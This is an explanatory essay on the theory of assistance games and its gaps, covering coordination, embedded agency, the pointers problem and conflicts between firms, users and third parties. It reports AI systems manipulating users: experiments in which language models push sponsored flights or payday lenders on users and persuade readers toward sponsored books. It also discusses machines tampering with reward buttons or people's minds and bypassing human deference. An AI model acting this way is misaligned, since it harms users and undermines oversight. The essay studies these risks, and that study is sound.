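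Emmons and colleagues motivate this example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but length does not appear in the formula. The summary works better because Boltzmann-rational people make more mistakes when little is at stake, and H can't tell from the summary that little is at stake. If real people's mistakes don't follow this pattern, R will have withheld the manual from her without any benefit.

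The less R trusts H's judgement, the more it gains by interfering. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products, where H and R each knew something about the products that the other didn't. When H chose almost at random, R did best by hiding four of the five, which amounted to choosing for her. When she was more reliable, the pair lost the benefit of what she knew if R hid too many.

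### More than one way to cooperate

R could also have learned which type of computer H prefers without misleading her. When both computers are ordinary, she could pick the left one to signal that she prefers the graphics type and the right one to signal that she prefers the ordinary type. But the opposite code would work just as well. If H uses one code and R the other, R will choose the wrong type every time, even though each is following a strategy from an optimal pair.

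Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that computing an optimal pair is "not the same as 'solving'" the game, because a real machine has to cope with coordination problems and with uncertainty about what the other player will do. They left the case of several optimal pairs to future work.

People often coordinate without an agreement by choosing whatever stands out. Two people who have to meet but forgot to set a time might both pick noon. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that H and R can do something similar by starting from what H would do alone. In the building-block game, this makes a block at the side the natural signal for A. They prove that this reasoning finds an optimal pair when each goal has its own signals and H loses nothing by signalling. The office-supplies game meets neither condition. H has three actions for infinitely many values of θ, and when θ is 0.49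 she gives up 0.02 to make herself understood.

### Learning to coordinate

H and R could also learn a code through practice. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game of T rounds. In each round, H sees her current θ and acts, R responds to her action, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

1. H runs an algorithm that uses the θs of earlier rounds to plan for both players, as if she controlled R too.
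2. She plays her half of the current plan.
3. For each action H can take, R keeps a separate record of how well its own responses have done, and uses it to choose the next one.

The machine has to relearn its half of the plan whenever the plan changes, so the person's algorithm rarely changes it, and the machine's learning rule has to adapt quickly. The machine needs only a list of its own actions and the rewards, not a prior or a model of the person.

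Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure the result by what they call assistance regret:

(1 − 1/e) · (reward of the best joint policy in hindsight) − (reward earned).

The regret provably grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Halving this bound on the average takes about 16 times as many rounds. If H and R agree beforehand on a code that lets her announce each new plan, the regret grows only with √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds. But the code requires some of the advance agreement that the method was meant to avoid.

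If each player has ten actions, the general bound gives no guarantee for roughly the first 600 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the code, that falls to roughly 100,000 rounds. These are worst-case limits, and real pairs might easily do better. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also say that the bounds may grow faster with the number of actions than necessary.

The factor of 1 − 1/e comes from the difficulty of choosing a good code. Suppose H has k signals and R can cook many dishes, each of which satisfies some of her moods. A code assigns one dish to each signal, so the problem is to choose k dishes that together satisfy as many moods as possible. One method keeps adding the dish that satisfies the most remaining moods. Each addition closes at least 1/k of the gap to the best possible total. After k additions, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap remains, which is less than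 1/e, or about 37 percent. Computer scientists have proved that no efficient method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible total in every case, unless a widely held conjecture is false. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that learning in assistance games has the same limit. This limit is on computation, so it would remain even if H and R knew everything about the game, although many particular games may be much easier.

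Their results still depend on several assumptions. H and R share one objective, H sees her θ in every round, and she follows the prescribed algorithm. Her θs can't depend on what the players do. If they could, an opponent choosing them might hold the pair to a score of 50 percent in a simple game with ten things H might want and nine signals, where the best joint policy in hindsight would have been right at least 90 percent of the time. The results also assume that no round affects the next one's options and that R has no private information, so the theory doesn't cover the CUDA example. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list longer interactions and an assistant with private information as open problems.

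R also sees the exact reward after every round. In the bandit game R never sees it, so H's requests had to be informative. A real assistant would have to ask H how satisfied she was, then interpret her answer as it does the rest of her behaviour.

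## Can the person and the machine be separated from the world around them?

When R asks H how satisfied she was, her answer reaches R as a physical event, such as a keypress. An assistance game leaves out this step and assumes that R observes H's action directly and knows that she chose it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define each player, the human H and the robot R, as only a policy, which takes in the history of the game and returns an action. A state can describe cups, roads and other people's computers, but not H's mind or the computer that runs R. R therefore cannot alter H's policy or damage its own. R can show H things, but her policy already fixes her response to every possible history.

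Researchers call the separation of an agent from its world a Cartesian split, after René Descartes, who thought that mind and matter were different substances. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two characters to explain what this split leaves out. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, and nothing in the game can reach his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed inputs and outputs, and her mind is too small to hold a full model of the world. Other things in the world can change her, and she can change herself. Demski and Garrabrant call Emmy an embedded agent, and real people and machines are like her.

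The idea goes back to an earlier agenda from the same institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how to formalise an agent that is "embedded within and computed by a complex universe". They cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, had to produce an oscillator. It produced a circuit that used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant.

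### Was that her answer?

In *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what someone wants from what she types. Her cat sometimes walks across the keyboard, so the programmers add a filter, but it also removes some of her odd but important messages. The AI might also take control of the keyboard, by accident or on purpose. Wentworth argues that no device could capture everything a person expresses and nothing else, so it wouldn't help for the AI to be uncertain about where her output channel is. One commenter argued more narrowly that engineers can build a channel for her answers but can't make it tamper-proof.

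In Russell's hotel example, R thinks there is a 60 percent chance that H wants the room. Suppose R asks her to press Enter if she wants it, and the cat presses Enter 10 percent of the time when she doesn't want it. If R knows about the cat, a keystroke raises the probability to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 94 percent. If R presses the key itself, the probability stays at 60 percent, because the keystroke would have happened whatever H wanted. But if R's designers defined H's action as any signal from the keyboard, R will be certain in both cases that she wants the room.

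R learns nothing by pressing the key itself if it knows that it is faking H's answer. A machine that maximises presses of a reward button, by contrast, has a reason to seize the button. Demski and Garrabrant describe Daniel Dewey's remedy, which removes that reason by having the machine judge each plan by its present estimate of what people value. R already works in much this way, since it judges plans by its beliefs about θ. The danger arises when R mistakes the effects of its own actions for H's choices.

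R can affect H's brain as well as her keyboard. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. After one dose, H herself would ask for more, and an R that attributed every request to θ would conclude that she had wanted the drug all along. Even if R had no incentive to influence H, it would have to decide which of her actions still express what she wants.

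Alcohol is a harder case because, as Wentworth points out, people often drink to lower their inhibitions. If H did so, her sober self wanted her to make less inhibited choices, at least for the evening. That gives the machine some reason not to ignore what she asks for when she is drunk, though ignoring it would otherwise seem sensible.

One partial safeguard is to get evidence about a situation from outside it. Demski and Garrabrant take this idea from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who call it decoupled feedback. R could ask H about the drug before she takes it, and ignore how highly she rates it afterwards. But H may not know enough to judge situations in advance.

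### Finding H in a physical world

The designers of an assistance game label one player H, the human. A real robot, R, would have to identify the human in its own model of the world, which might consist of camera images or a simulation of physics.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with the much simpler goal of producing diamond, which the machine's programmers have defined by its atomic structure. If the machine's best model of the world describes quantum physics instead of atoms, something has to specify which parts of that model count as carbon atoms. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as real. Nobody has a definition of a human being as precise as the definition of diamond.

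R could learn to recognise people from examples, as image classifiers do. This would work most of the time, but R searches for the plans that score best, and some of those might satisfy something that only resembles a person. Wentworth adds that R could drug H, or even replace her, without changing anything the classifier detects. R needs what Demski calls "stable pointers to value", which are ways to refer to what H wants that don't encourage R to tamper with her.

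If R does find H, it may still struggle to understand her. Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine playing an assistance game with a toddler. The toddler may be too irrational to have a goal, or may want something that makes sense only in a mistaken picture of the world. An adult who chose the questions carefully could make the toddler seem to want almost anything. A much more capable R might be in the same position with an adult H, who would also have trouble supervising it.

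### Wanting something that isn't in R's model

A person's mistaken picture of the world is a problem even if the Cartesian split is real. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, assumes a perfectly rational person with a clean boundary between herself and the world. Her values depend mostly on latent variables, which are things she infers and can't observe directly. For example, she wants her friends to be happy, not just to look happy. But R's model of the world may have no variable that matches hers. The 2016 game avoids this problem because H and R observe the same state and the reward depends on it, so they share their concepts by definition.

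Demski (2021), in a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem*, uses depression as an example. People talk about it as a hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose H wants to be rid of a hidden condition that she thinks causes her poor sleep, low mood and inactivity. R has a more accurate model in which poor sleep lowers her mood, low mood makes her inactive, and inactivity disturbs her sleep. R's model contains no hidden condition, so R has to find a substitute for it, and the treatment R chooses depends on that substitute.

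| What R tries to achieve | Treatment R chooses | What R expects to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hidden condition, according to H's own model | The tablet she believes in | Her mood improves slightly |
| Fewest symptoms this week | A strong sedative and stimulant | The symptoms vanish, then return |
| Break the cycle of symptoms | Sleep training | All three symptoms fade over several months |
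| Make H believe she is cured | Reassurance | The symptoms continue |

Most people would choose sleep training, but H may refuse it because she thinks it treats only a symptom. An R that learned from her choices could then conclude that she didn't want it. Wentworth describes the general dilemma. If R uses H's model of the world, it will predict badly, but if it uses its own, the thing she values may not be defined in that model.

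Asking H to compare results doesn't remove the problem, because she can judge only what she notices. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks worlds low if she sees mass graves in the news, so the AI learns to prefer worlds where killings stay out of the news.

Wentworth treats the problem as one of translation. Some concepts should translate well, since even an alien would probably notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that studying one helps predict others. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists and suggests relying on H's own standards for trusting someone else's judgement. For example, H might believe that an outstanding psychiatrist could tell how depressed she was better than she could. R should likewise use a model that, by H's own beliefs, tracks what she cares about. H has to expect R's estimate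 to match the truth rather than her own estimate, because R could make the two estimates match by fooling her.

In the depression example, R could show H that people like her stayed well after sleep training. If this convinced her that R's model of depression was better than her own, R could act on it with her approval. This answer is promising, but it depends on H being able to tell whether R is reliable or merely persuasive.

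It also leaves cases where H wouldn't know what to think. Demski imagines someone who wants to please the ghosts of her ancestors, and so is honest, works hard and doesn't murder relatives. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she might keep her old rules, drop every value she had explained by ghosts, or drop only some. R might be able to predict her reaction, but she might not trust it. She would want help to think it through.

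### Would common sense be enough?

People deal with most of these problems without a theory. They ignore text a cat has typed, and they know what a friend means by depression. In a discussion of Wentworth's 2019 essay, Rohin Shah predicted that capable machines would do the same, because most useful tasks require common sense. Toddlers often take things too literally, so children seem to learn common sense, and Shah saw no obvious reason why a learning algorithm couldn't learn it too. Developers would still have to make sure a machine applied its common sense to their instructions and didn't deceive them.

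Wentworth replied that a machine can tell a cat from its owner without having any reason to care about the difference. If the machine's objective refers to the keyboard, the cat's input counts. He made a similar reply to a reader who expected an advanced AI to understand ordinary English. If someone promises to press an AI's reward button in return for a fusion generator design, the AI may know exactly what she wants and still give her a design with side effects that she will notice only after she has pressed the button.

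Since that exchange, language models have learned to use words like "depression" much as people do, which supports Shah's prediction about understanding. Wentworth's objection is about what the machine's objective refers to, so this doesn't answer it. In an assistance game, R's objective is H's reward, but the designers still have to specify which events in the world count as H's actions.

### A machine in its own model

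The machine may not be separable from the world either. Alex Flint argues that an AI with a detailed enough model of its surroundings will eventually discover the hardware it runs on. If it can then predict its own behaviour, it will run into paradoxes when it considers what would happen if it acted differently. He expects machines to misbehave if their design assumes they are agents separate from the world and gives them no way to drop that assumption.

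R chooses the action with the highest expected reward. To calculate how likely an outcome would be if it took an action, R divides the probability that both happen by the probability of the action. If R is already certain that it won't take the action, both probabilities are zero, and 0/0 is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant give an example with worse consequences than an undefined number. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about how much each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking $5 brings more, it takes $5, and otherwise it takes $10. Let P be the statement "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0."

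1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic any statement of the form "if A, then B" is true when A is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's logic is strong enough to prove this.
4. By a result called Löb's theorem, a logic that can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P. So a proof exists, and the agent takes the $5.

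More thinking doesn't correct the error, because the agent's mistaken belief about the $10 keeps it from taking the $10. If R had to choose between acting at once and deferring to H, the same reasoning could lead it to bypass her because it had proved that asking would be worthless.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour may not help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that always turns left. It expects turning right to go badly, but only because it believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It could learn more by occasionally trying actions at random, but some of an assistant's random actions would harm H.

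Even an R that knows its own program may not know what the program will do. Soares and Fallenstein call this logical uncertainty and illustrate it with a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone could know every part of the machine and still be unable to work out where the ball will land. The theory of assistance games uses ordinary probability theory, which excludes logical uncertainty by assuming that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

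The game also treats R as a single player, but software can exist in many copies. Suppose H and her neighbour have identical assistants bidding for similar flats. If both assistants bid low, each person gains 3. If one bids high, its owner gains 5 and the other person gets nothing. If both bid high, each person gains 1. An assistant that treats the other's bid as fixed will always bid high, so each person gains 1. But identical programs in identical situations will make the same bid, and each person would have gained 3 if both had bid low. Soares and Fallenstein note that nobody has a satisfactory theory of such choices, particularly when the copies are not quite identical.

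Demski and Garrabrant draw more cautious conclusions than Flint. They use the example to expose a gap in the theory of choice, not because they worry that intelligent machines will have trouble predicting their own actions, and they point out that people take the $10 without difficulty. When a commenter asked Flint exactly how a machine would misbehave, he called it a fair request and said he hoped to write more on the subject. The paradoxes show that R's rule for choosing actions doesn't carry over unchanged to a machine that models itself, but they don't show that a practical assistant would fail in this way.

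### Putting the mind into the state

A modeller could try to repair the game by adding H's mental state, m, to the state of the world, w. The transition rule becomes T(w′, m′ | w, m, aᴿ), so R can affect her mind, and her actions follow from w and m. R now faces an ordinary decision problem, in which H is part of the environment.

Treating the human, H, as part of the environment loses some of the game's purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made H a player so that she would have an incentive to teach. Without that role, she will teach only if the modeller writes teaching into the transition rule.

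The larger state can distinguish an H who says yes after careful thought from one who says yes because of a drug, but, as with adding θ to the state, the mathematics doesn't determine which of them R should believe. The modeller has to specify which mental states produce actions that express θ. The example of the person who drinks to lower her inhibitions shows that this isn't only a question about brains.

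Adding R's own computer to the state creates another difficulty, because R's model of the world would then have to include itself. Wentworth has suggested a way to fit such a model inside R's computer. A short program can define an infinite list and compute each entry only when it is needed, and a small mind could represent a large world in the same way. But R could still use the model to predict its own next action.

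### Limited machines

A defender of assistance games could accept all this but argue that the split is a good approximation for limited machines. The Minecraft assistant affects its player only through what happens in the game, and it has no model of its own hardware. Demski and Garrabrant accept some idealisation and study agents that no computer could run, but they think embedded agents also face problems of a different kind, which a better approximation to Alexei wouldn't solve.

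Whether the approximation is good enough depends on how many ways R can affect H and itself that its model leaves out. Limiting R's intelligence doesn't guarantee that the approximation will hold, since the genetic algorithm that turned a circuit board into a radio was not intelligent at all. But that algorithm ran on physical hardware, and a designer who restricts what R can touch has a better case for ignoring the effects its model leaves out.

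An R that is smaller than the world may also misjudge θ, even if it never reasons about itself. When none of R's hypotheses is exactly true, Bayesian learning still guarantees that R will predict nearly as well as its best one. If that hypothesis starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, R's total prediction error, measured in bits, will exceed the hypothesis's own by at most about 10, however long R watches. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that there is no such guarantee for latent variables. θ is a latent variable, so R could become very good at predicting what H does and still be wrong about what she wants.

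Flint adds that designers use the agent model twice, once when they think about the machine and again when they build its model of people. They can revise their own view of the machine whenever they like, but the machine can revise how it models people only if its designers have made that possible.

### Theories without the split

Soares and Fallenstein posed a more ambitious problem, which they call naturalized induction. They asked what the equivalent of Solomonoff induction would be for a learner that is computed by its own environment. Solomonoff induction, the best-known ideal of learning, considers every computer program that might be producing the learner's observations and favours the shorter ones, but it treats the learner as standing outside those programs.

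In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel present a formal theory that they say lets an agent find itself in the world instead of starting with a fixed boundary between itself and the world. The agent's hypotheses cover both the physical state of the universe and the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running, and the agent can use it to identify itself as one of them.

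The theory is "infra-Bayesian" because its hypotheses can be sets of probability distributions instead of single distributions. This lets the agent leave the result of a computation completely open. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform breaks down and implies that nearly every program is always running.

So far, this work has produced definitions and proofs but no practical assistant. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy reported little progress on its open problems and no new ones, and still considered it the best guess about naturalized induction. Kosoy thinks the strongest objection is that the theory seems to conflict with human preferences. It requires that an agent never prefer that fewer computations run. If minds are computations, the agent couldn't want to prevent a mind from existing, even one that would only suffer. Kosoy had found no solution that avoided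 strange philosophical conclusions.

Kosoy also thinks it is unclear whether the theory can reasonably describe humans, and has sketched a separate approach to the pointers problem. In this approach, H starts with a loose model of the world that gives her values meaning, and everything she might learn fills in its details. R adopts her values and starting beliefs, so she has reason to approve of its plans. It can still do better than she would because it has other sensors and a computer to think with. The sketch assumes that the world fits H's loose model, so it would not help the person who lives to please her ancestors' ghosts if her model did not allow for a world without ghosts.

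## Why should the designer, the user and the machine want the same thing?

R adopts H's values only if someone builds it to. An assistance game gives both players the same payoff and leaves out the person or company that built R. But the builder chooses R's payoff, prior and model of H. For the game to describe a real assistant, the builder must make these choices for H's benefit and know how to carry them out.

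Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend the common payoff by contrasting machines with employees, as Russell does. An employer faces what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which a principal wants an agent with desires of his own to act on her behalf. Machines have no such desires, so on this account misalignment in AI "arises entirely from the information asymmetry" between human and machine, and designers who knew the correct reward function could program it in.

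This argument assumes that the designers would want to program in H's reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that a designer and an AI agent "share, in principle, the same goal", which the designer sets. They also write that the values of the user and other people affected by the machine matter. If the designer and the user want different things, a machine that perfectly shares the designer's goal can still work against the user.

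### The firm's share

Suppose a firm builds R, and R has to choose one of two products for H. Let w be the weight on the firm's benefit in R's objective, so that R maximises (1 − w) times H's benefit plus w times the firm's.

| | Worth to H | Worth to the firm | R's score at w = 20% | R's score at w = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Option B | 7 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

If w is the firm's share, R scores A at 10 − 10w and B at 7(1 − w) + 8w, or 7 + w. R therefore picks B when w exceeds 3/11, or about 27 percent, and H gets 3 less than she would have gotten from A.

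R may know exactly what H wants and still pick B, so missing information can't explain her loss. Learning more about her wouldn't help, and might even make R better at finding options like B, which benefit the firm and are just good enough for her to accept.

A mixed payoff also gives H a reason to mislead R. At a share of 30 percent, R picks B by 7.3 to 7.0. If H can convince R that B is worth only 5 to her, B's score drops to 5.9 and R picks A. She has no reason to do this in the original game, so R can treat her behaviour as an attempt to inform it. Once the payoffs differ, R has to consider that she may be exaggerating.

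Researchers have proposed payoffs of this kind for real products. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) describes an auction for influence over the parts of a language model that make it more likely to recommend a particular brand. The auction's objective includes the user's utility as well as the platform's revenue, which discourages interventions that make the answers much worse.

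The two interests can also overlap. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform that chooses its quality, advertising and subscription price together. A more capable assistant better understands what a user is looking for, which makes its advertising more valuable and gives the platform a reason to improve the service. But advertising also makes the service less useful to her. The example above is extreme because the firm gains nothing from A.

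### Advertising in assistants

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google began showing advertisements in its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and that OpenAI began piloting them in ChatGPT in January 2026. The pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what language models do when the company running them profits from a choice that is bad for the user. They asked 23 models to act as flight-booking assistants and suggested, without insisting, that they favour airlines that paid the company a commission. The models could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent.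 Both models now have successors.

Wu and colleagues also fitted a payoff like R's, a weighted sum of the user's utility and the company's. Most models responded to how much the expensive flight would hurt the user, but less consistently to the size of the commission. Many recommended the sponsored flight at a high rate whatever the figures were. This looks more like a general readiness to follow the company's suggestion than a careful calculation of its profit.

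Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten open models and two of the original ones. Asking first for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations by the open models from 46.9 percent to 1.0 percent, so a user could largely protect herself this way, but she would have to suspect that she needed protection. In another test, the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, and a user then described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials.

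Wu and colleagues wrote the users' requests and the company's instructions themselves, and Maier and colleagues reused them. The results show how easily a company could turn an assistant against its users, but not that any company has done so. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed the official documentation of the main assistants as of May 2026. According to that documentation, advertisements are labelled and kept separate from the answer, and some companies have committed to having none in their products.

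An experiment suggests that labels may not be enough when the assistant itself does the selling. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the catalogue at random to be "sponsored". When people used a search engine that placed these books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one. When they talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, 61.2 percent did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced this only to 55.5 percent, and the change was not statistically significant.

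The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, because they were chosen at random. People were also about as willing to give up their book for a dollar whether or not a chatbot had persuaded them. So the experiment shows that a firm can steer most people's choices, but it doesn't show that they ended up with worse books.

The firm's interests can also affect how R learns. Suppose H cares a lot about battery life and a little about weight, and the sponsored laptop is the lightest. If R asks her only about weight, she will answer truthfully and R will recommend the sponsored laptop. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this possibility with simulated shoppers. The component that makes the final recommendation has no information about which product is sponsored, and may faithfully follow the evidence it has. The bias comes entirely from the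 choice of questions. This matters for assistance games because asking questions is one of the main things R is supposed to do well.

### Users who don't care about others

A builder with no interests of her own could give R exactly H's payoff, and R might then harm other people. Suppose H can gain 10 by doing something that makes her neighbour lose 15. If H counts each unit of her neighbour's loss as v units of her own, the action is worth 10 − 15v to her, and R will help her do it whenever v is below two thirds. If H is malicious, v is negative, so her neighbour's loss makes the action worth more to her and gives R a further reason to help.

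In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes that machines take account of the preferences of all the people they affect, not only their owner's, and he considers giving less weight to motives such as envy. Whether or not adding up preferences is the right moral ideal, it means that H and R no longer have the same payoff. In the neighbour's case, R's total is −5 while H still gains 10.

This also weakens R's reason to defer to H. Her approval now shows only that an action is good for her. If an action would leave her 5 worse off and her neighbour 20 better off, R would do best to go ahead without asking, because she would probably say no. A designer who wants R both to protect third parties and to obey H's off switch has to give it another reason to obey.

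H could also get her way by exaggerating. If she convinced R that she would gain 20 at her neighbour's expense, R would calculate a total of 5 and help her. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in a game where several people demonstrate what they want and a robot then acts for the group. In one simulated grid world, a person whose wishes were very different from another person's did best by showing the robot a misleading route.

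They adapt a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that manipulation is hard to avoid. A rule for combining people's demonstrations is safe from manipulation if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. When the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, the only deterministic rules with this property either allow just two outcomes or let one person decide.

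People have less reason to mislead the robot if doing so hurts them, for example by giving them a worse result during their demonstration. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, shows that people reveal their preferences honestly if they earn a large enough share of the reward through their own actions. A more capable robot would presumably do more of the work, which would make this condition harder to meet.

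*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on how AI could lead to human extinction, questions whether it is enough to study one person and one machine. It calls each party that delegates work to an AI system a stakeholder, which can be one person or an institution organised well enough for the system to treat it as one. The agenda leaves open when it is appropriate to treat an institution this way.

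The agenda argues that success with one stakeholder and one system would soon lead to situations with many of each. Outsiders would want some control over a powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and other research groups would try to build their own.

People might manage this without new technical methods. The agenda mentions the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But it also mentions the May 2010 stock market "flash crash", which happened when competing traders' algorithms interacted. It doesn't predict which example will be the better guide, but recommends preparing for many stakeholders and many systems before they arrive.

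### Can training produce this payoff?

Suppose a builder is benevolent and has settled whose interests R should serve. In the mathematical game, she only has to write R's payoff into the definition. But developers of modern AI systems train the program that chooses the system's actions rather than writing it themselves.

Rohin Shah describes deep learning as a search over possible programs for one that performs well on the training data. For R to be safe in the way it would be in an assistance game, the program that the search finds would have to be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Training only constrains the program's behaviour on the training inputs, and many programs would behave the same way on them. Shah says nobody knows how to ensure that the search finds one that reasons in the right way.

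For example, developers might reward R for checking with H before it books a hotel. One program might check because it is unsure what she wants, while another has only learned to ask before booking a hotel. Both behave perfectly in training, but if H later lets R manage her savings, only the first has a reason to ask before moving money.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a reward function doesn't specify a goal. During training, a reward changes the program by strengthening or weakening whatever computations led to an action. Turner compares a reward to a learning rate, the setting that determines how much a program changes in response to each example. On this view, giving R a reward of 10 for pleasing H makes R more likely to do similar things again, but R won't necessarily value her pleasure at 10 or care about rewards. Turner used to treat reward functions as specifying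 goals, and now calls this a misconception.

If Turner is right, even a perfect measure of H's reward wouldn't guarantee that R shared her payoff. Telling a trained system what its payoff should be doesn't guarantee it either. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to consider only the customer's interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it at rates that were often above 90 percent.

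Even if these arguments are right, training can produce a helpful assistant. The Minecraft assistant learned by playing an assistance game, and it helped real players. But during training, its developers knew which house the simulated player wanted, so they could calculate the correct reward. Nobody has that kind of information about a real person's life, so the reward would have to come from something developers can measure, such as ratings or purchases. A firm could choose a measure that suits its own interests.

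Shah thinks assistance games are a very good framework, and he would be excited to work on them if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search. Designers could then write R's uncertainty directly into the program. He therefore objects to using the game as a recipe for building systems with deep learning.

### A target for builders

In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell calls assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He doesn't claim that building one into a current AI system would meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. He also says that the real game involves many people, changing rewards, and information that nobody has in full. On this view, the common payoff describes what a good assistant would aim for, regardless of what firms build. In the two-product example, the target is A, and an assistant that picks B falls 3 short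 of it.

This is a fair reply to the complaint that firms don't behave like the designer missing from the game. An engineer can define what makes a bridge safe without assuming that every builder wants to build a safe one. But Russell's proposal for provably beneficial AI also needs someone to adopt the target, and the mathematics gives firms no reason to adopt it.

The target also depends on who takes the role of H. Hadfield-Menell's example of a party with goals to communicate is Facebook, which could use an assistance game to tell its recommender system what kinds of content it wants to promote. He points out that such systems record how much people use the site but not how much they regret using it. Better ways of stating goals could help a firm that wants to reduce its users' regret. But if the firm is H and has the interests shown in the table, a perfectly aligned R will always pick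 B.

### What law and norms could add

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, and they argue that nobody can write a complete reward function either. In an example they take from earlier work on AI safety, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't cover vases. A human worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes would walk round the vase. She knows that she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it, and she would probably feel guilty.

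Law and social norms thus add terms that the parties left out of their contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think machines will need something similar. R would learn to predict which actions a community would condemn and subtract a penalty for them from its payoff. In the neighbour's case, any penalty above 10 would stop R from helping an indifferent H. This would protect third parties without requiring R to add up everyone's preferences.

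They accept that machines are hard to punish with fines or loss of reputation, and suggest that R's penalty should work more like guilt. That brings back the problem of training a system to have a particular payoff. R would also learn whatever norms a community has, which may be cruel or let a firm put its profits first.

They also borrow from economics the idea of "sell the firm to the agent". A worker who buys the business bears all the consequences of her decisions, so she no longer needs a detailed contract. For an AI system that tags photographs, this might mean rewarding it for the whole network's growth, advertising revenue and reputation, as well as for correct tags. They suggest that a news feed could likewise learn the values of Facebook's users, advertisers and others, "and hence Facebook". But a firm that profits from one outcome doesn't automatically share the values of a user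 who would prefer another.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that if an employer can measure only part of a job, a strong incentive for that part may draw effort away from the rest. Paying teachers for test scores, for example, encourages them to neglect teaching creative problem-solving. A firm can measure its revenue much more accurately than it can measure H's benefit, so giving revenue even a small weight in R's payoff might distort R's choices. The firm may serve H better by leaving revenue out altogether.

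### Giving the builder a motive

H could punish the firm by leaving if she discovers that it steered her to B. In the table, the firm gains 8 from B, so it will prefer A only if the probability that she notices, multiplied by what the firm loses when she leaves, exceeds 8. In the book experiment, an unlabelled chatbot tried to persuade people, and 22.3 percent of them said they had noticed any bias. At that rate, the firm would have to lose about 36 for the threat to work. An auditor who could inspect the system and caught 80 percent of such cases would need to impose a penalty of just over 10.

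In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers already owe users something like this loyalty. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has undertaken to act in another person's interests and has discretion over things that matter to her. Lange thinks developers take on this role when they design an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it over a long period. She can't inspect its training or check whether it serves her.

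On this account, a developer has a conflict of interest if measures of engagement or retention influence how the assistant treats users, and this is wrong even if no user is worse off. The developer has to eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop. In the example, the firm could eliminate it by setting w to zero. Lange's argument is a moral one that draws on law. Related proposals to treat online services as fiduciaries have faced sustained criticism. A duty of loyalty to H would also do little to protect her neighbour, so designers would need separate rules about harm to other people.

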